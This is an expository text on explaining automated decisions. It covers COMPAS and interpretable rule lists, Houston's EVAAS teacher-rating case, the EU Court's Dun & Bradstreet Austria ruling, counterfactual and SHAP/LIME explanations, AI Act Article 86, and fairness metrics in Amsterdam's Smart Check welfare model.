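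where λ sets the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.005, a rule earns its place only if it reduces the error by at least half a percentage point. The program can also prove that no other list does better by this measure on the same data.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) compared such lists with COMPAS on ProPublica's data. They divided the data into ten parts and tested each part with a list learned from the other nine. The lists were right for 66.5% of people on average and COMPAS for 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between the ten tests. Like COMPAS, the rule lists had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for white ones, so making the model readable did not remove the disparity.

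Rudin considers this result typical of data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading its models, because this exposed errors in the data that it could correct.

She also rejects the usual alternative of keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation, which a separate model produces after the fact. An explanation model that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong about the original's output for one person in ten. Even a model that matches every output can give the wrong reason. Criminal history is correlated with race in the data, so an explanation model might attribute a man's high risk score to his being Black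 when the original model never used race. Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

There are several objections to the comparison with COMPAS. equivant complained that the two-question scale used in a similar study had not been validated on outside data. Angelino and her colleagues did test their rules on people whose records had not been used to create them, but all of these people came from one Florida county, whereas several states have tested COMPAS. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also reports an important error in the files that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Both models were tested on the same data, so the error need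 not favour either, but it makes the accuracy figures less certain. The test also counted every COMPAS score of five or more, out of ten, as a prediction of arrest, which ignores the difference between a five and a ten. Finally, unlike the three rules, COMPAS assesses needs as well as risk.

These are good reasons not to sentence people by the three rules, which Rudin and her co-authors do not recommend, but they are weaker reasons for keeping COMPAS secret. equivant took the "virtually equal" accuracy of the two-question scale as confirmation that COMPAS performs well. But if COMPAS has no measurable advantage over a much simpler formula, keeping it secret does not give the courts better predictions. The readable rules also let a defendant ask why a 19-year-old man with no record should count as a likely offender, although, as with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, someone still has to explain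 the reason behind the rule.

### How Houston rated its teachers

Houston's school district began using the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) in 2011. The software company SAS owned the system and calculated the ratings. A value-added model is meant to measure how much a teacher contributes to pupils' progress. It uses the growth in their test scores instead of the level, so that a teacher with weak pupils does not start at a disadvantage.

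According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), EVAAS compared the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result between −1 and 1 meant "no detectable difference" from the average, from −2 up to −1 meant "below", and under −2 meant "well below", with matching grades on the positive side.

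Suppose a teacher's pupils gained three points less than the average. With a standard error of 2, the result is −1.5, or "below". With a standard error of 1.4, which might reflect a larger number of pupils, the same three points give −2.14, or "well below". The rating therefore depends on the strength of the evidence for a shortfall as well as its size.

Pupils' performance made up half of a Houston teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and evaluated principals on whether the district met it. About a quarter of the teachers rated ineffective left in 2013–14.

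The district gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of their linked pupils. But SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far greater access to the code than any teacher.

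### The ruling and the settlement

The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In May 2017 the judge, Stephen Smith, refused to dismiss their claim that the district had denied them due process. He relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over a drug test after the laboratory's urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute. Smith thought a general description of EVAAS was inadequate for the same reason.

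The district's answer to a frequently asked question damaged its case. When teachers asked why it could not recalculate a score that contained a mistake, the district replied that it would have to pay for a new analysis of everyone, and that this "has the potential to change all other teachers' reports". Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility".

With any relative measure, correcting one result changes the others, usually by a tiny amount. If an average covers 1,000 classes and a correction raises one class's result by ten points, the average rises by 0.01, so every other class looks 0.01 points worse. But SAS reported scores to two decimal places, and a teacher just above a cut-off could drop into a lower category. Smith also saw a larger problem, which is that if each score depends on all the others, a teacher cannot verify her own without the data behind everyone else's.

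The district argued, much as Wisconsin's lawyers could, that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith did not believe that an officer would feel free to ignore it, given the district's targets. The score's role in the decision is probably the main legal difference between the cases. Loomis's judge had said that the score changed nothing, and Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Houston, however, had written the score into its reasons for dismissal.

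The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that EVAAS was too volatile and biased to be a rational way of judging them, but the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had also agreed that the scores correlate with effectiveness as measured by tests. Smith treated this question as separate from the due process claim, which concerned whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method, not whether the method measured good teaching.

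The ruling only allowed the due process claim to proceed and was not a final verdict. The parties settled in October 2017. According to the union's press release, reprinted in *Good news VAM is dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge. The AFT, the national teachers' union, reported that the district also agreed to set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

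### What secrecy protects and what disclosure would give

The best argument for secrecy is that it protects a company's investment in research. Northpointe spent years on its research, and Rudin, Wang and Coker accept that protecting such work encourages companies to do it. But they reply that academics already build and give away recidivism models that predict as well as COMPAS. A company can also protect an invention by patenting it instead of hiding it. Wexler explains that a patent stops others from using an invention for 20 years, even if they arrive at it independently, while a trade secret lasts only as long as the owner can keep it. According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe was trying by 2020 to make its model public under a patent, which suggests that its business did not depend on secrecy. Smith's solution in Houston let SAS keep its secrets but did not let the district rely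 on them to dismiss teachers.

Companies also worry that people will manipulate a score once they know the formula. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who works to raise their credit score becomes more creditworthy. This is too optimistic for interview answers, since a defendant who knew the weights could lie about how hard it is to find work. But nobody can change their age or past arrests by learning the formula. The risk of manipulation is therefore a better argument for leaving the interview questions out of the risk score than for hiding the weights.

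Schools may also want to keep exam questions secret so they can reuse them. This doesn't justify much secrecy here, because recalculating a teacher's rating requires pupils' marks, not the exam questions. Pupils' privacy is a more serious obstacle to disclosure.

With the weights, the rules for combining answers and the comparison group, Loomis could have recalculated his COMPAS score, seen how much his gender affected it and shown the judge how much it duplicated his criminal record. This probably would not have shortened his sentence. Rodríguez would have gained more, because he could have corrected the wrong answer in his assessment and shown the parole board the new score.

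The code alone would have been nearly useless to a Houston teacher. To check her rating, she would also have needed the test histories of her own pupils and of pupils across the state, which no district could simply hand over. An independent auditor with access to the code and the test histories could have checked the rating for her, but the district would still have had to agree to rerun the analysis if the auditor found a mistake. Even with a correct rating, she would not have known why growth in her pupils' test scores should decide whether she kept her job. The settlement leaves that question open, since its terms would let Houston dismiss teachers over value-added scores again if it found a version that teachers could check.

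## A refused phone contract: what European law accepts as an explanation

An Austrian woman, whom the court papers call CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells credit assessments, had rated her as unlikely to pay. Unlike Eric Loomis, CK could rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. She still spent years trying to establish what that phrase meant.

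### The dispute over €10 a month

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her the information. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score. The decision was final, but D&B disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought D&B had already complied.

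CK sued again, this time in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what information D&B had to give her. The expert's list included the data D&B had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information she was given. She had good reason to check it, because the score D&B had sent her indicated very good credit, whereas the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

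The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the GDPR required. The Court replied in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the first Austrian court had ruled in CK's favour.

### What the Court required

The Court held that the GDPR gives a person in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and why it produced its result. The firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, concisely and in plain language, and cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse not to. The Court reasoned that the GDPR also lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

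For the same reason, the Court held that a firm does not meet its duty by handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. A complete MYCIN trace would probably fail this test. The bank's loan formula is short, so a lender might argue that it isn't complex.

The Court said, as an example, that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation: it states what would have had to be different for the output to change. The Court allowed this form of explanation but did not require it.

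CK also had reason to think D&B's information was false, and a short explanation is harder to check than the expert's long list. The Court of Justice held that she could obtain the profile D&B had actually used and an explanation of why it differed from the score she had received. She could also see her personal data to check that they were correct. But the ruling did not automatically entitle her to the formula or to other people's scores, so she might still need someone else to test D&B's account.

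Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when that access would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled out this blanket exclusion. A firm that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The justices in Wisconsin, by contrast, ruled on COMPAS without seeing its weights.

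The ruling requires little justification from companies. D&B could describe its procedure and principles without defending the use of someone's address to predict whether they will pay a phone bill. European data protection authorities go slightly further in their guidelines by also asking firms to say why they consider the data pertinent, at least when the firms build profiles of people (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*).

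### Different facts, different result

The refused loan applicant, with an income of €30,000, one missed payment and one recent move, scored −1.3 and needed 0. Each additional €10,000 of income adds 0.8 to the score, so €16,250 more (1.3/0.8 × €10,000) would have been enough. The bank could truthfully write, "You would have received the loan with an income of €46,250," or give one of several other explanations.

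| What would have been different | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €46,250 | 0 | Approved |
| No missed payment | −0.1 | Refused |
| No recent move | −0.7 | Refused |
| No missed payment and no recent move | 0.5 | Approved |
| No missed payment and an income of €31,250 | 0 | Approved |
| No recent move and an income of €38,750 | 0 | Approved |

Four of these changes would each reverse the refusal, and the bank can choose which one to mention. If it mentions only that an income of €46,250 would be enough, the applicant has no reason to check whether a clerk booked the payment to the wrong account. If the applicant finds the mistake and has it corrected, the bank will still refuse, but an extra €1,250 of income would then be enough.

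Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 as a way to help people understand, contest and alter decisions without opening the black box. To produce one, the bank only needs to run the model again with different inputs, which is as easy with a neural network as with a formula. But the explanation doesn't show whether the model's rules, such as the one about house moves, are justified.

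People may also treat a counterfactual as advice about the future, which is riskier. Suppose the applicant finds a job at €46,250 in another city and moves there. With two recent moves, the score is −0.6, and the applicant now needs €53,750. The bank might also change its threshold in the meantime. If it required a repayment probability of 0.83, even someone who had stayed put would need about €66,400.

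Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar case in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. A bank tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she would get a loan if she had $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that being 34 by then won't matter and that saving more than $14,000 can't hurt. With a simple model she may be right. But many lenders could use something like a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. In such a model, a small change in another input may cancel the benefit of the savings. The researchers prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about a model's behaviour unless it holds over a region around either the suggested values or the applicant's present ones.

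One proposed remedy is an explanation card, a short text in which the firm states the limits of its advice. An example card for a decision tree trained on German credit data advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It says this will work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and warns that a change in job or number of dependants might alter the result. An applicant could follow this advice more safely than the counterfactual alone.

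### Which factor counted most

Instead of describing a different case, a bank could say how much each fact contributed to the refusal. This is a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. For a weighted sum like the loan formula, a natural way to calculate the share is

weight × (applicant's value − average value in a reference group).

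The table compares the applicant with two groups, which might be everyone who applies and people who narrowly qualified. Both groups have an average income of €30,000, so income contributes nothing.

| | All applicants (average 0.9 missed payments, 0.2 moves) | People who narrowly qualified (average 0.1 missed payments, 0.2 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the group | −0.70 | 0.26 |
| Share of the missed payment | −1.2 × (1 − 0.9) = −0.12 | −1.2 × (1 − 0.1) = −1.08 |
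| Share of the move | −0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.48 | −0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.48 |
| Applicant's score | −1.30 | −1.30 |

The move counts four times as much as the missed payment when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but the missed payment counts more than twice as much as the move when the comparison is with people who narrowly qualified. Both columns use the same model and applicant, and both sums are correct. Because the lender chooses the reference group, it can avoid discussing house moves by using the second group and truthfully naming the missed payment as the main reason.

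SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, extends this calculation to models in which inputs interact. It switches the inputs from reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input causes. Suppose the bank adds an extra penalty of 0.5 for people who have both missed a payment and moved, and compares the applicant with someone who has done neither. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 1.2 to the penalty and the move then adds 1.1. If the move comes first, it adds 0.6 and the missed payment then adds 1.7. The averages are 1.45 for the missed payment and 0.85 for the move.

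SHAP has divided the extra penalty equally between the two inputs. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model determines which of them caused it. The original loan formula has no such interactions, so the order makes no difference and SHAP gives exactly the figures in the table.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, instead makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. In its simplest form it would recover the loan formula's own weights, −1.2 and −0.6, so the missed payment would count twice as much as the move, whatever the reference group. LIME estimates how one more missed payment or move would change the output near this case, while SHAP measures how this applicant differs from other people.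 The two methods can rank the same two facts in opposite orders, even for a model that anyone can read.

### Explanations from an interested party

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) documented such conflicts among the explanation methods then in use. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. An online study found no agreed way of dealing with them. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

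Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one model's prediction for one person, based on 12 inputs. SHAP gave the first input a large share of the importance, while DiCE gave the largest share to the ninth. They argue that such disagreement is tolerable when everyone wants the same thing. Engineers debugging a model can try several methods and keep whichever helps them find the fault. But a bank that expects an applicant to challenge its decision has a reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to contest. It can vary the method, its settings, the reference data and even the exact form of the model, and an outsider may not be able to detect this.

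They conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable where the two sides have opposing interests. Examiners would do better to test the decisions directly, and legislators who don't want to leave firms this much discretion should forbid black boxes for these decisions, as Rudin also proposes. Their experiments show that a firm could mislead people in this way, but not how often lenders do.

Engineers can answer part of this criticism. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as LIME and SHAP do on the loan formula. The firm should then say what it measured. Banning black boxes would not remove the choice of reference group, since the loan model is readable and still yields both columns of the table. But a ban would let an applicant who had the formula notice that the bank had chosen the more convenient reference group.

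Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, two of the 2022 critics, are among the researchers who now propose explanation cards. Günther and colleagues show how a card for SHAP might help a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A standard plot may show that the share assigned to age rises with age, which suggests that the model predicts more risk for older patients. But for one patient in their example, raising only the age lowers the predicted risk, because changing the age can also change the shares that SHAP assigns to other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. The card adds a band to the plot that shows how much the prediction can change as age varies. If the band is wide, the doctor should not conclude from the plot that a higher age means a higher predicted risk.

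In such a case the card shows that an explanation is misleading but does not supply a better one. The firm still writes the card and chooses the explanation on it. But the card commits the firm to specific claims, such as that the advice holds for any savings above 100 Deutschmarks, and an examiner with access to the model could test them.

### Whether the GDPR contained the right all along

Before 2025, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people any right to have an individual decision explained. Only Recital 71 mentions "an explanation of the decision reached", and it is part of the preamble, which is not binding. Articles 13 and 14 require firms to provide information about the logic of automated decisions around the time they obtain someone's data, when there is usually no decision to explain yet. Article 15 requires the same information on request, which someone can make after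 a decision. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. When it permits them on the basis of a contract or consent, people can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that these articles required only a general description of the system. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the question was badly framed, since the rights together required explanation in practice. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would help people much even if it existed. An accurate explanation can still be useless to someone who wants to correct or contest a decision, and Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency fallacy" in which firms appeared to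 comply without giving people anything of value.

The Court of Justice essentially adopted the combined reading, finding the right in Article 15 and using Recital 71 and the right to contest to interpret that article. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) still describes scholars as divided between a limited "right to be informed" and a full right to explanation. After CK's case, the more useful question is how much a firm has to explain. The Court requires an explanation that helps people contest a decision, but Edwards and Veale's doubt remains because the judgment doesn't show how often firms will provide one.

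The word "solely" also limits the right. A firm might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each automated result. The Court had made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. The rule may still not cover a decision by a bank employee who treats the score as one consideration among many.

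### The AI Act's right and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more of these mixed decisions. The current text of *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the final decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes most systems for assessing creditworthiness. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so CK would probably still have to use the GDPR.

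BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough to support a complaint. The AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, but someone who doesn't know that a bank used unsuitable data or had no effective human oversight has little to base a complaint on. BEUC also wants firms to explain significant decisions without being asked and, if they refuse, to give reasons within a short deadline.

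BEUC's argument about purpose extends the Court's reasoning in CK's case, where the purpose of the explanation determined its content. The argument is persuasive, but Article 86 covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a bank could describe both without mentioning how its supplier tested the model. Someone would have to examine the technical documentation to discover biased training data, and an authority is better suited to that task than a loan applicant.

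It is unclear whether anyone can use the new right yet. Shortly before the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading that article has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under the Act before then.

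The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps using an unchanged scoring system might never owe an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

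Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that refuse credit to state their principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. According to the official commentary, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

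The reasons can be very brief. Under the commentary, a lender can write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived somewhere for too short a time, or why that matters. A refused applicant might receive a two-line letter citing a late payment and length of residence. That would be enough to prompt the applicant to check their payment record. If the lender had relied on a credit report, another federal law would entitle the applicant to get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. But the letter would not give any figures or justify penalising people who move.

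The commentary also narrows the lender's discretion over the reference group, but doesn't remove it. A lender that uses a scoring system may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants, or it may use another method that gives substantially similar results. Switching between those two groups reversed the order of the reasons in the table of attributions. A lender would presumably list both reasons if there were only two unfavourable facts, but with 30 factors and room for four reasons, the choice of group could determine whether the applicant hears about the house move at all.

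American applicants routinely get an explanation, though it is less than the Court of Justice required for CK. A lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision, while CK had to go through two Austrian courts and the Court of Justice to establish what explanation D&B owed her.

### Who holds the evidence

In CK's case, the phone operator refused the contract, but D&B had calculated the score. The operator could hardly have explained a formula that D&B kept secret. Because the Court treats such a score as a decision in its own right, CK could demand an explanation from D&B.

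Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. This makes sense for some of the applicant's questions, which the bank should be able to answer because it set the threshold, decided how much the score should count and can reverse the refusal. But a bank that buys its scores may know as little about how they are calculated as Houston's school district knew about EVAAS.

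From December 2027, the Act will require the system's provider to give deployers the information they need to interpret its output. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanation cards could form part of this information. Under a rule that the European Parliament and Council rewrote, firms that supply models or other components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access they will give. The bank may not be a party to this agreement, which is between the supplier and the provider.

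Even without the formula, a bank that can submit altered applications to the system could discover that an income of €46,250 reverses the refusal. It could also calculate attributions by comparing the applicant with its own customers. But it could not learn from these tests why its supplier had included address changes, or whether the supplier had checked how they affect renters. If the missed payment was on a loan from another bank, the evidence that a clerk recorded it wrongly would be in that bank's records.

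## Amsterdam's Smart Check: an explainable model that welfare recipients rejected

Smart Check was a program for deciding which benefit applications Amsterdam's welfare department should investigate. City staff could explain how it worked because they built it themselves and chose a kind of model that people can read, whereas a bank that buys its scores may be unable to explain them. The staff presented Smart Check in detail to a council that represented welfare recipients, and the council asked them to stop the project.

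### A replacement for the first screening

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records or summon the applicant to city hall, and they sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. Meanwhile, the applicant waits for the money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account by reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, told them that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

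Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace caseworkers' initial review of welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection, since recipients have to repay any excess benefits.

Dutch authorities had a bad record with fraud-detection algorithms. The national government used one to look for fraud in childcare benefits, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court ruled the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy.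 Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The Smart Check team set out to avoid repeating this history.

### Fifteen features and a threshold

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable model that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe with the formula

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

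For Smart Check, E[y] is the estimated probability that an application is worth investigating. The function g is the inverse of the logistic function in the bank's loan model, and it converts this probability into a score that can take any value. β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one feature, such as the applicant's assets, raises or lowers the score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, in case their combination matters. The bank's formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

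Training builds the curves from many small decision trees. It makes a tiny correction for one feature, then moves on to the next, cycling through the features many times so that their order doesn't matter. Anyone can then plot each curve and read off a contribution. To make a prediction, the model only looks up the contributions and adds them.

In an example with invented numbers, the constant is −0.30. An applicant's three registered addresses add 0.35, their assets add 0.10, and an earlier spell on benefits subtracts 0.05. The combination of several addresses and an earlier spell adds another 0.20. The total is 0.30, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.57. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so this one would go to the investigators. Without the pairwise term, the total would be 0.10 and the probability about 0.52, so Smart Check would not flag the application.

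Readable models seem to lose little accuracy. On five public datasets, Nori and colleagues found explainable boosting machines about as accurate as less readable methods such as random forests. This supports Rudin's view of tabular data, although Nori and colleagues ran all the models at their default settings.

Smart Check used 15 features, including earlier applications for benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age. It also avoided postal codes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background. The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.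 The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

The curves therefore describe what investigators had found, or thought they had found, among people whom caseworkers had already picked out. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) similarly argues that when these models are used to control wind farms, their explanations are transparent but an expert may still find them unjustifiable. It proposes training the full model first and then letting experts remove or add terms, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate. In Amsterdam, some of the pressure to remove terms came from people on benefits.

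### The Participation Council's letter

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. City employees first presented Smart Check to it in late 2021, explaining the model's purpose, data, variables and bias analysis. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said members wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" They remained unpersuaded after two more meetings. In March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it.

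The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections. The Council thought it discriminatory to treat variables such as year of birth as signs of risk. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

In response to the first objection, the developers reduced the number of variables and removed age and others that might introduce bias. They also took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly, but they set aside the demand to stop. The concern about democratic control had little effect either, because members of the elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the city was informing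 them, not asking them to vote.

The city had serious arguments for continuing. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Caseworkers already examined every application, so the alternative to Smart Check was their own judgement, and the city had little evidence that this was reliable. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said that the city would see whether the system worked rather than insist that it must.

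The 3% figure is also weaker than it looks, because Smart Check was meant to find all kinds of mistakes, not just fraud. But the Council raised specific objections in its letter, one of which the city accepted, and this doesn't fit de Koning's explanation that the Council opposed Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group".

A better explanation of the model could not have answered the other two. Whether it is proportionate to score every applicant to find a small number of errors depends on how much an investigation harms people and how much the errors cost. Amsterdam could explain technically each contribution to each score, but the Council was asking it to justify the whole project.

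### Whom the first model wrongly flagged

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first version on applications from the previous year. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. A "clean" application is one that did not warrant investigation.

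| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share of clean applications flagged | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The third row is the product of the first two:

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong.

The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants (53.04% were flagged × 33.33% of those flags were wrong) and 13.7% of Dutch applicants (34.58% × 39.60%). A flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right, but the model flagged non-Dutch applicants so much more often that they were still about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. An official who looked only at the share of flags that were wrong could conclude that the model was unfair to Dutch applicants.

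The city chose to equalise the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the measure in the second row gave too much weight to the model's efficiency and too little to the harm to vulnerable groups. People can debate this reason, so it is part of a justification. On the third-row measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

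The model's curves would not have shown any of this, because nationality and gender were not among its 15 features. The difference came from features correlated with them. The city found it by counting outcomes in each group, which it could also have done with a neural network.

### When measures of fairness cannot all be equal

The dispute over COMPAS had already shown that two sensible measures can give opposite verdicts on one score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that explains why. For any group,

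FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, the share of people who actually belong in the category the model is meant to detect. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of clean applications that the model flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model misses.

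The Amsterdam figures let us calculate the share of each group's applications that were investigation-worthy. For non-Dutch applicants, wrong flags were 17.68% of all applications and 43.88% of the clean ones, so about 40% of applications (17.68/43.88) were clean and 60% were investigation-worthy. The same calculation gives an investigation-worthy rate of 47% for Dutch applicants. Both rates are far above 3%, so either the tested applications were unusual or the label covered much more than fraud. The people who applied the label may also have caused part of the gap between the groups.

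If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the equation implies that their false positive rates differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the usual two exceptions, which are that all three measures can be equal if the base rates are equal or if the model is perfect. The model doesn't have to be perfect, though. If it never flags a clean application, FPR is 0 and PPV is 1 in both groups, and FNR can also be equal even if the model misses some cases. The three measures can also be equal if all the model's flags are wrong. In Smart Check, the base rates differed and the model flagged some clean applications.

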